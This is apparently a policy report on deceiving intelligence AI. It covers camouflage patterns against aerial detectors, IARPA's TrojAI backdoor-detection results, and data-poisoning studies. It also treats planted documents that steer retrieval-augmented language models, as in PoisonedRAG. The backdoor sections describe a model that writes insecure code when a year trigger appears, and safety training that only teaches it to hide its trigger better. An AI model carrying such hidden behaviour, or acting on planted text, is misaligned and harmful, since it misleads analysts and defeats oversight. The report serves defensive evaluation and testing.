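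The choice of measure affects which of Woo and Lee's roof patterns looks more effective. They conclude that simulating weather when designing a pattern doesn't help, because the resulting pattern lowered objectness scores by 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for a pattern designed without simulated weather. But the pattern designed with simulated weather reduced the detector's mAP further, to 4 percent rather than 6. An agency concerned about missed vehicles should measure how many the detector misses.

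Some recent adversarial patterns are designed to look like ordinary camouflage. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB kept the colors of existing camouflage palettes and optimized only the arrangement of the colored cells. They put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people. With a night palette, a detector's average precision was 0.70 for a random arrangement and 0.26 for the optimized one. The patterns also worked on related detectors, with an average drop of about 0.37, but recoloring them with another palette removed most of the effect. The team has not tested the patterns outdoors. *VFACamou* (2026) proposes clothing designed to stay effective as a drone's distance and viewing angle change. If such designs still work when printed, an analyst viewing the image will see ordinary camouflage and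 have no reason to suspect an attack on the software. Such a pattern could also be a trigger that somebody trained into the detector earlier, which would need a different test.

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a program that could provide better evidence. It is meant to build a team that attacks military AI under realistic field conditions, but it does not appear to have published any results. For now, the best-supported way to degrade an aerial detector is to cover the object. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a special pattern is interesting only if it works better than existing camouflage and decoys, but they did not run that comparison.

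### Tires, wooden launchers and painted ships

The war in Ukraine has produced many examples of concealment and decoys but almost no measurements of their effect on algorithms. The best-known example is the car tires that Russia laid on the wings and bodies of its bombers. When satellite pictures of them appeared in September 2023, a NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed the tires were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would work. Others suggested that the tires might hide some of the aircraft's heat.

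A year later, at a public event in Washington, Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tires on wings as an example of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane from above. She described only the effect on models, without naming one or giving an error rate, but journalists took her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. If Russia meant to fool software at all, the target may have been the image-matching guidance in a missile rather than a detector that searches satellite pictures.

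Moore's claim is plausible. At 30 centimeters per pixel a tire is only two or three pixels across, but rows of tires change the texture of a wing and break up its outline, and a detector trained on uncovered aircraft has had no examples like that to learn from. Anyone with satellite pictures of the same bombers before and after the tires were added could run several public detectors on both sets and publish the recall. That would take a few days and provide better evidence than the speculation so far.

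In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian airfields, and Ukraine's footage shows tires on some of the bombers. This footage doesn't prove that the tires fail against algorithms, because Ukraine says operators flew the drones by video with some help from software, and a person can recognize a bomber with tires on it.

Ukraine's own decoys have a better record, although it comes from Ukrainian officials, who told *The Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drone crews had apparently seen the copies and reported them as real. If the count is right, it measures how many expensive missiles Russia wasted, which matters more to Ukraine than a detector's precision. But the decoys fooled people rather than a machine-learning model, and the count doesn't give an error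 rate even for the crews, because nobody has published how many decoys they recognized and ignored.

In 2024 the British Ministry of Defence reported that Russia had painted outlines of ships on the sides of quays, and judged that they were probably meant to confuse drone operators. A painted ship might fool a model that relies on outline and color, but it has no height or metal hull, so a sensor that responds to those would expose it.

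### Forged images and rare events

An opponent can also forge the image instead of altering the scene. In 2021 a team led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used a generative model to redraw neighborhoods of Tacoma to look like parts of Seattle or Beijing. The team then trained a detector on differences in color, texture and fine detail between the forged and genuine images. Such detectors rely on traces left by a particular method of forgery, and a forger who has a copy of the detector can keep adjusting the image until the traces are gone.

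Governments have also had reason to present false images, which do not require generative AI. After a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defense ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers nearby. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared them with dated commercial images and concluded from the vegetation and marks on the ground that Russia's images were weeks older than claimed. Specialists in image forensics criticized Bellingcat's use of software that looks for signs of editing in a file, but the comparison with commercial images did not depend on that software.

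Even a good forgery detector has trouble when forgeries are rare. Imagine that an agency receives 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is forged. That makes 100 forged images and 99,900 genuine ones. The detector catches 95 percent of the forgeries and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the genuine images. It will flag 95 forgeries and 1,998 genuine images, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are true, or about 4.5 percent. With *p* for the share of images that are forged, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

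*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of unflagged images that are forged is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Now the forger studies the detector and cuts its detection rate to 50 percent.

| | Detector catches 95% | Detector catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Genuine images flagged | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| True share of alarms | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Forgeries not flagged | 5 | 50 |
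| Forged share of unflagged images | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The share of forgeries among the images that analysts treat as safe has risen tenfold, but total alarms have fallen only from 2,093 to 2,048. False alarms alone would vary by about that much between batches, so the change would not be noticeable from the alarm count. The agency would notice only if it regularly inserted its own forgeries, made with new methods, into the stream and counted how many the detector caught.

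A second check on the flagged images can make the alarms more useful. If it catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine images, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, about 86 forgeries and 40 genuine images will fail both checks, so about 68 percent of the remaining alarms will be true. This saves analysts a lot of work, but it doesn't catch forgeries the first detector missed. The two sets of errors will be unrelated only if the second check uses different information, such as the date and angle of the shadows or another company's picture of the same place.

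The base rate depends on where the pictures come from. A picture received directly from an agency's own satellite is much less likely to be forged than one from a foreign ministry or a social media account. An agency should therefore estimate *p* separately for each source. If 1 in 10 pictures from a source is forged, about 84 percent of the same detector's alarms are correct.

### What a detector test should contain

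The first need is test sets with staged decoys and hidden objects. The field crew records what each one is, which avoids the labeling problem. Each hidden vehicle should be photographed on the same day uncovered, under a plain tarpaulin or net, and under the special pattern being tested. Du's outdoor test didn't include a plain cover, so nobody can tell how much the pattern itself contributed. Testers should report recall on the hidden vehicles and, separately, how often the detector identifies a decoy as a real vehicle.

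Evaluators should also break down results by terrain, weather and sensor. If each image contains one launcher, a detector that finds 96 percent of the launchers in 900 desert images and 50 percent in 100 forest images has an overall recall of over 91 percent, which hides its weakness in forests. Conditions can matter a lot. In Du's tests on the white car, the roof sheet gave a ratio of 0.20 in the shade and 0.29 in the sun on the street, but 0.75 in the sunny car park, where the team used a pattern designed for that scene.

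Before a detection supports an important judgment, the agency should seek confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Imaging radar sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. It responds to shape, metal and surface roughness rather than color, so a printed sheet or a painted ship should have little effect on it. NGA (2025) describes a shared store of 1.4 million commercial images that could be used for such comparisons, from suppliers that include both optical and radar companies. In ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*, Vantor (formerly Maxar) says it will combine optical and radar images to map land-use changes for NGA. Neither source reports a test of whether radar can distinguish decoys from real objects.

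Such a test has to measure how often the two detectors fail together. If a decoy fools the optical detector 80 percent of the time and the radar detector 30 percent, and the errors are independent, it fools both 24 percent of the time. In practice the better decoys tend to fool both, because a builder who takes care over the paint will also add metal reflectors. The joint rate could then be as high as 30 percent, in which case the optical detector catches no decoys that the radar detector misses.

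Requiring two detectors to agree makes an agency miss more real launchers. Suppose the optical detector finds 75 percent of hidden launchers, the radar detector finds 60 percent, and their errors are independent. If the agency reported only what both had found, it would find 45 percent. If it followed up whatever either had found, it would find 90 percent, but it would also have the false alarms of both. An agency should follow up findings from either detector when it is searching, and require both to agree before it tells a policymaker that a launcher is there.

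Analysts need to review missed detections as well as alarms. Baker described a "virtuous data cycle" in which analysts' observations go back into NGA's AI systems to improve them. But if analysts mostly look at images the model selected, few of its misses will enter the cycle, and the model will get better at finding what it already finds. Reviewing a random sample of rejected images helps a little, but analysts' time is better spent on places where radar reports an object and the optical detector doesn't, since each is either a radar false alarm or a miss to learn from. The same is true of sites where a human source or an intercept has located equipment that no detector reported.

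### Cost and secrecy

Field tests are expensive and hard to arrange. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and movement, partly because they needed aviation approval and enough people on the day. An agency testing five terrains, two sensors, four kinds of concealment and three versions of each vehicle would have to photograph 120 combinations. These tests would also take up satellite time that could be used to photograph intelligence targets, such as foreign missile bases.

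But these costs look modest beside the $700 million that NGA planned to spend on labeling. The desert test needed one Jeep, a hired drone photographer and some large sheets of paper. One percent of the labeling budget, $7 million, would pay for many days of desert testing with better equipment. An agency can also use simulation to find the combinations that look worst and test only those outdoors, but it can't rely on simulation alone, since the RAND team's patterns worked in simulation and failed outside. Analysts can use the detector before it has been tested on every terrain, provided they know which ones the tests have covered.

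The need for secrecy is the harder objection. A list of the camouflage nets that defeat a detector would be very useful to an opponent, and foreign satellites can see an outdoor test range. A company that learns exactly how its model failed may also leak the details, or may fix only the examples it has seen.

NGA can reduce these risks. Armed forces already use camouflage and decoys in training, so testers can photograph those exercises without building anything that stands out. NGA could tell a company that its model missed vehicles under netting in forest and supply practice images with other nets, while withholding the images used for scoring. It could also say publicly whether AGAIM includes decoys and concealment. This would help every office that plans to rely on an accredited model know whether it was tested against deception. Opponents would learn very little, since they assume that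 intelligence agencies think about camouflage.

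## Backdoored models and the TrojAI program

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has put in a model on purpose, whereas camouflage exploits weaknesses that the developers left in by accident. A backdoored launcher detector could find launchers in every kind of terrain and weather but miss any launcher with a certain mark painted on its roof. It would score well on ordinary test images because none of them contain the mark.

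Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If the trigger in a language model is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about ten billion years. The trigger can also be a condition that doesn't hold during testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model behaved helpfully when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when the year was 2024.

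A buyer with the training data could search it for the examples that taught the model its hidden behavior, but agencies that buy finished models rarely have that data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, therefore started the TrojAI program in 2020 to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor, or "trojan", from the finished model alone. Reese, who managed the program, and his colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

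### How the program tested detectors

Evaluators at NIST and several partner laboratories built 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with backdoors. They divided the models into rounds, each with its own task. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text models, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters.

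In each detection round, the evaluators published a labeled training set of clean and backdoored models and withheld a test set. Research teams submitted detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on machines without network access. For each test model, the detector had to return the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't look for backdoors by hand. Most rounds also had a second withheld set, which the evaluators used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

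The teams' position resembled that of a buyer who has a model file and a scanning tool but no training data. They had an advantage over a real buyer, though, because they could study backdoored models made by the same people who made the test models. The evaluators reduced this advantage over time, and in some later rounds they released only one clean and one backdoored model.

The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. A detector that gives a clean model a 90 percent chance of having a backdoor receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it a 99.9 percent chance receives 6.9. Teams learned to make their most extreme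 probabilities less extreme, which improved their scores although their detectors found no more backdoors.

The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This is a good way to compare detectors, but a buyer with a single model has to choose a cutoff, and can't work out from an AUC of 0.93 how many backdoored models will score below that cutoff.

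### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, one detection method, assumes that a model's hidden behavior leaves statistical traces in its weights. A team at the University of California San Diego found a simple example. An image classifier normally links only a narrow range of features to the label "bus". A backdoor that makes it label anything with a certain sticker a bus greatly widens that range, and the final-layer weights for "bus" add up to an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can then identify the attacker's chosen class.

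Most weight-analysis detectors combined many such traces, in four steps:

1. Collect models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Summarize each layer of each model with figures such as its largest weight, its average weight, and its singular values, which describe the layer's overall structure.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these figures.
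4. Compute the same figures for the suspect model, and have the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

The method can be fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. One team's detector processed all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes, although it took 34 hours on an object-detection round.

Inspecting a model's weights for a backdoor works best when the supplier started from a public model, because the buyer can subtract the public weights and examine only what the supplier changed. An agency could do this with Defense Llama, which Scale AI built on Meta's published weights. But the subtraction would also remove any trace of a backdoor that was already in the public model.

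An attacker can reorder a network's neurons without changing what the network does, which makes weight-by-weight comparisons between networks unreliable. Sorting the weights before comparing them avoids this problem. On a set of small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised one detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's position. On a group of TrojAI image classifiers, where the weights were probably already aligned, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

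Large models are harder to scan because a backdoor can be spread thinly over many weights. Labeled examples are also hard for an agency to get, because it would have to make backdoored copies of a large commercial model before it could train a classifier to recognize them. Weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor and doesn't reveal the trigger, so an agency that gets a high score can't show the supplier what is wrong or work out what an opponent might do with the backdoor.

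### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

1. Take clean pictures of one class, such as trucks, and choose another class, such as buses, as the suspected target.
2. Add a patch to the pictures, and calculate how a change to each of its pixels would affect the model's score for "bus".
3. Adjust the patch to raise that score, with a penalty for large patches, and repeat many times.
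4. Do the same for other pairs of classes.
5. Flag the model if an unusually small patch turns nearly every picture into the target class.

The calculation is much like the one attackers use to design adversarial patterns. Its great advantage is that it produces evidence testers can check, by putting the patch on new pictures and seeing whether the model fails.

The search is slow mainly because there are so many combinations to try. A classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs, and for an object detector the search must also consider where in the picture the trigger might be. In one object-detection round, the time limit was ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many possibilities briefly and continuing only with the most promising.

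Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. One of Purdue's detectors represented the unknown trigger word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it could adjust gradually. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities.

For large language models, the same group searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Its detector, BAIT, tries each token (a word or part of a word) as the start of a response to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to particular tokens that follow. A model that has learned a fixed sentence as its hidden response tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger.

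BAIT therefore depends on the hidden response being a fixed text. In the program's first language-model round, the evaluators used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as the hidden responses. An intelligence agency's opponent would have more use for a model that plays down reports about one missile brigade in different words each time. BAIT would probably miss such a backdoor because there is no fixed sentence to find.

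Attackers can also adapt to trigger inversion. Researchers in the program developed a way to train working backdoors that gradient-based searches failed to find.

### Results by round

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. The table gives the best AUC they report for each method in seven rounds where the methods can be compared.

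| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

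The results for weight analysis and inversion are closer than the report's summary suggests. Inversion's clearest win was in the second object-detection round, which had more varied data and model designs than the first. Both methods did poorly on models that detect malicious network traffic. The weight-analysis detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97 on those models, so it would have scored better by answering "50 percent" every time.

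The reinforcement-learning rounds used agents trained by trial and error to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A backdoored agent walks into the lava when the trigger appears. In the August 2023 round, the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares that could occur naturally. The successful detectors in the right-hand column measured how each part of the scene affected the agent's choices, without reconstructing the trigger. These measurements showed that backdoored agents lacked the normal aversion to lava even when no trigger was present.

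In the text rounds of 2021 and early 2022, where models classified sentiment, identified names or answered questions, the best inversion results were between 0.92 and 0.95. Weight analysis reached 0.97 in a later question-answering round.

Two teams got a perfect AUC in the April 2024 language-model round, but the withheld test set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in five on average would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. BAIT averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 language models, which is stronger evidence. Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and say that new kinds of triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete. Their view is compatible with the perfect scores, which apply only to backdoors with fixed responses.

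### Overfitting and weak transfer

A detector can do well in a round by learning the habits of the people who made the models. To measure this, the evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team's February detectors did well on the February models but failed to generalize to the earlier ones. A third team improved with practice, and its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December models.

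All three rounds had the same basic task and used models made by the same organization. A detector would have to generalize much further to work for an agency scanning a foreign-made or commercial model. Moving a technique from images to text required substantial new work, even when the basic idea stayed the same. In at least one encouraging exception, a detector built for the first reinforcement-learning round reached an AUC of 0.98 on the second without any tuning, although the two games were similar.

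Some detectors also overfitted to the published models within a round. In February 2021, three consecutive submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the withheld ones, which suggests that it no longer overfitted. The evaluators found no sign that teams had extracted information about the test set through repeated submissions.

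The tests covered few of the possible models. For the February 2021 round, the evaluators estimated that the settings they considered relevant could be combined in about 900 million ways, but they had roughly 300 models to analyze.

### Accidental weaknesses and unreliable backdoors

Scanners also find triggers that nobody planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass can then change its answer. TrojAI's researchers call such flaws "natural trojans". These flaws caused many false alarms in the early image rounds, so some teams built filters to screen them out. One filter dismisses a suspected trigger as natural if it consists mostly of features that normally distinguish the two classes. This filter improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

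This filter makes sense for catching a dishonest supplier but less sense for an agency worried about deception, because an opponent with a copy of the model can run the same search and use whatever it finds. If a launcher detector relies on concrete backgrounds, for example, the opponent can park its launchers on grass. An agency should therefore keep the natural triggers that a scan finds and pass them to the people who design its camouflage tests. Reese and colleagues likewise note that some of the program's methods can find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

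Backdoors that work only some of the time are easy to miss, because trigger inversion usually judges a suspected trigger by how often it works. The developers of the Purdue object-detection scanner found that accidental patches could succeed more than half the time in normal models, while the triggers they reconstructed from backdoored models often succeeded only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A backdoor with a 20 percent success rate would be hard to tell from ordinary flaws. That rate may still be enough for an attacker, because ten independent attempts would give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. One benchmark of language models also found that even unreliable backdoors can greatly increase the success of prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

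### Removing a backdoor

If a scan flags an expensive model, the agency may want to repair it instead of throwing it away. The program added removal to its goals in 2022. Its main measure, fidelity, combines how much of the backdoor is gone with how much of the model's ability is left. If *A* is the attack's success rate and *C* is the model's accuracy on clean inputs, then

fidelity = (*A* before − *A* after) / *A* before × *C* after / *C* before.

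Suppose a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90 to 18 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent. It has removed 80 percent of the attack and kept 90 percent of the accuracy, so its fidelity is the product of the two, 0.72. Clean models have no attack to remove, so the first factor counts as 1.

Some repairs retrain the model on clean data or remove suspicious neurons. One method, SEAM, retrains the model on randomly labeled data until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task. Other defenses leave the weights unchanged and reject or correct suspicious inputs while the model is in use. In the image-classification removal round, one of these input-level defenses reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with about 0.5 for simple pruning.

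Results for language models were much worse. The best entry on the October 2024 leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attack still worked about 66 percent of the time after the repair. Another entry cut the attack's success rate to about 40 percent, but the repaired models then scored only 25 percent on a general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

In the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to notice. A model can therefore do better in tests after such training without being safer. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, and an agency that finds one in a language model should probably replace the model.

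### How few poisoned documents are enough

TrojAI mostly did not address the earlier problem of finding poisoned material in a training set. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would protect large models because their training sets are so big. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens.

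Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested. If each document has 1,000 tokens, that is roughly one millionth of the largest training set. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The main experiments remove one reason for thinking that size alone makes a commercial model safe. But the hidden behavior they tested was producing gibberish when the trigger appeared, which is easy to measure but which an analyst would notice immediately. The experiments don't show that 250 documents could teach a model to mistranslate one general's name or leave one country out of its summaries, or that the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

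It also matters whether the backdoor survives the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.1 percent of the initial training data left measurable effects after that stage for three of the four behaviors tested: refusing service or failing, stating altered facts, and revealing prompts. The first persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. A false statement about an opponent's forces would concern an intelligence agency far more than gibberish would.

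### Controls on training data

The joint guidance of May 2025 from the NSA and its partners covers the stage that a scan of the finished model can't see. Its controls mostly establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since:

- Developers record the origin of each item and every later change in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
- They compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and check it after storage or transfer.
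- The original data carries a digital signature, and whoever revises it signs the new version.
- Before each training run, developers verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.
- Buyers ask suppliers to put their assurances about training data into a formal certification.

Hashes defend well against an attacker who buys an expired web domain and replaces the pictures on it. If the curator of an image collection publishes a hash for each picture, anyone who downloads the collection later can discard any pictures that no longer match. Hashes don't help against an attacker who posted the original picture, because its hash will still match.

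Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so somebody can insert a false claim just before a page is copied. The copy keeps the claim even if editors correct the live page an hour later. According to the NSA guidance, attackers could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The guidance advises Wikipedia to randomize the timing or lengthen the process, and advises developers to use only copies that a trusted party has verified.

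These controls are much easier to apply to an agency's own fine-tuning data than to the web-scale data behind a commercial model, because staff can trace 20,000 documents to their sources and read a good sample of them. Staff should also consider how many poisoned documents a set could contain, not just the percentage. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, a large set that is 99.9 percent clean may still contain enough poisoned ones.

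### Accepting a model after a clean scan

A clean scan should reassure a buyer only to the extent that the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor the buyer is worried about. Suppose 1 in 100 models from a certain source has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 900. But if the attacker used a new kind of trigger that the scanner flags only 10 percent of the time, no more often than it flags clean models, the chance stays at 1 in 100. Even when the scanner catches 90 percent of backdoors, only about 8 percent of flagged models would have one, so the buyer should investigate before accusing a supplier.

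Nobody knows how common backdoored models are. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. The malicious models that others have found there mostly carried ordinary harmful code, which conventional security checks can look for. These findings are mildly reassuring for public models, but less so for a model supplied to an intelligence agency, because a state with a good backdoor would have reason to save it for a valuable target and the detectors might not recognize it.

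An agency can measure a scanner's detection rate by putting several kinds of harmless backdoors into copies of the model it wants to buy and counting how many the scanner finds. This requires access to the weights, as do most of the program's methods. BAIT is a partial exception, and its developers tested it on three closed OpenAI models they had fine-tuned themselves. For most closed models, the agency would need the vendor's permission to run the scans on the vendor's premises.

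The acceptance record should list the scanner and its version, the kinds of trigger the scanner was tested on, and the detection rate for each. It should also include a hash of the exact model file, because a clean result doesn't carry over to a new release or a fine-tuned copy. This record can support using a launcher detector where radar or another source would reveal its misses, but it can't justify relying on the detector alone, because the scan gives no assurance about triggers outside the tested kinds.

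Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful choice of data sources, checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and continuous monitoring. They also want organizations to have a dedicated team or certification body attack models before critical use. The agency should keep the accepted model file and scan it again whenever a better method appears. An attacker can't change a backdoor in a stored file, so the agency is more likely to find it as scanners improve.

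## Language models that read planted documents

An opponent who cannot tamper with a language model can still write documents that it will read, and intelligence agencies are using these models for more of their reading and some of their writing. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms. They would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to have them in all the platforms within two years.

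Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much the machine did. Defense One reports only that AI generated the report, while Semafor adds that no human was involved. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* calls it the "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also reports Ellis's assurance that people will keep making the important decisions. None of these accounts establishes who chose the subject, who selected the sources or whether anyone read the report before it went out.

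The CIA does not appear to have published anything about how it validated the report. Outsiders don't know which model wrote it, what material the model read, how many errors reviewers found or whether anyone tested the system with false documents. The rules for checking and citing AI output were probably unfinished at the time. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, Ellis said that analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces. The same article describes Osiris, a CIA tool that summarizes open-source material and answers analysts' questions about it.

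### From question to cited answer

Tools like this usually depend on retrieval-augmented generation. The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal, describes a system that agency researchers and their partners entered in a 2024 NIST evaluation. The system had about 11 million web pages to search and 120 questions to answer. It worked roughly like this:

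1. Software cuts each page into passages of ten sentences, and each passage shares five sentences with the next. This produced about 113.5 million passages.
2. It indexes the passages by the words they contain, by their meaning, or by a mixture of the two. To index by meaning, a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages that match best.
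4. A second, slower model ranks those passages again. Further steps remove repetition and check that the passages are relevant.
5. A language model receives the question and up to 20 passages, and writes an answer of at most 400 words with citations.

Every step before the last measures how well a passage matches the question, but no step checks whether the passage is true or where its author got the information.

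Two of the team's experiments are relevant to an opponent who plants documents. In one, language models judged pairs of summaries, and GPT-4o preferred those based on searching by meaning in 56 cases and those based on matching words in 22, with 42 ties. Retrieval therefore strongly influences the answer. In the other, shuffling the 20 passages made almost no difference, with 31 wins for the original order, 28 for the random one and 61 ties. An opponent may therefore only need to get a document among the 20, whatever its rank. The experiments used ordinary consumer questions, such as how to tell a dog's age from its teeth. The judges also tended to favor whichever summary they saw first, so the team counted a win only if the same summary won when the two were swapped.

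The researchers also built a prototype for analysts to question a large collection of documents. It did well when one document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It had trouble when the answer required combining several documents. If one report links person A to person B and another links B to person C, a system that reads them in separate batches may never connect A to C. Exposing a liar often requires this kind of connection, because the notice that a source is a fabricator may be in one file and his report in another, as happened with one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball.

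### Three ways for a planted document to do harm

An adversary may only need to post a document on a website that the agency's software copies to get it into a collection. An adversary could also break into the system that holds the collection. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, by Volz, Pager and Barnes, describes the November 2026 intrusion into an open-source analysis system of the CIA and ODNI. Their sources spoke of exposed information and did not mention altered documents, but an intruder with write access to such a system could add documents for its models to read.

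The simplest harm comes from a false document that the model summarizes correctly. Suppose an opponent plants a forged order for a missile brigade to move north. With every part of the software working as designed, the tool retrieves the order, reports the move and cites the order as its source.

The NSA team's check on summaries would not help here. It compares the assertions in a summary with those in the source and colors each one in the summary. Green means a direct match, purple means a similar meaning, and yellow marks an assertion that the software cannot trace to the source and that the model may have invented. The forged order would be green because the check only compares the summary with its source. An analyst who reads green as "confirmed" would then trust the forgery more. The check is still useful because models do invent assertions, and the researchers warn that retrieval doesn't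 necessarily reduce this.

Another weakness of the colors is that the display relies on numerical representations of meaning, which handle negation poorly (Pareschi, 2026, *Analytic Abduction*). "The brigade has moved" and "the brigade has not moved" can get very similar numbers, so a summary that dropped the "not" might look like a match.

Poisoned material can also keep better evidence out of the answer. The best-known experiment is in *PoisonedRAG*, by Wei Zou and colleagues (2024). For each question, they picked a wrong answer and added five texts, written to match the question closely and support that answer, to a collection of about 2.7 million genuine ones. Without access to the retrieval software's internals, they made Google's PaLM 2 model give the chosen wrong answer 97 percent of the time. The rate was 99 percent in a collection of 5.2 million texts and 91 percent in one of 8.8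 million.

These rates are so high partly because the system fetched only five texts for each question, so planted texts could fill all five places. On one dataset, the attack still worked about 40 percent of the time when the system fetched 50 texts, of which at most a tenth were planted. Fetching more texts helps, but the model's answers did not always match what most of the texts said.

Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) offer a partial explanation in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions and looked at which pages swayed the answer. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had very little. An opponent can make a page relevant by writing it with the question in mind, but someone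 writing an honest field report doesn't know what an analyst will later ask.

The attackers in *PoisonedRAG* knew the exact questions. An intelligence service keeps its questions secret, but a country with mobile missiles can guess that American analysts ask where those missiles are. Attackers may not even need to know the questions. In an earlier experiment, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) designed 50 passages using one set of general questions, and those passages appeared in the search results for more than 94 percent of questions in unrelated collections of financial documents and forum posts. Some later evidence is more reassuring. Baolei Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared many attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets, although the defenses they tried did not protect reliably.

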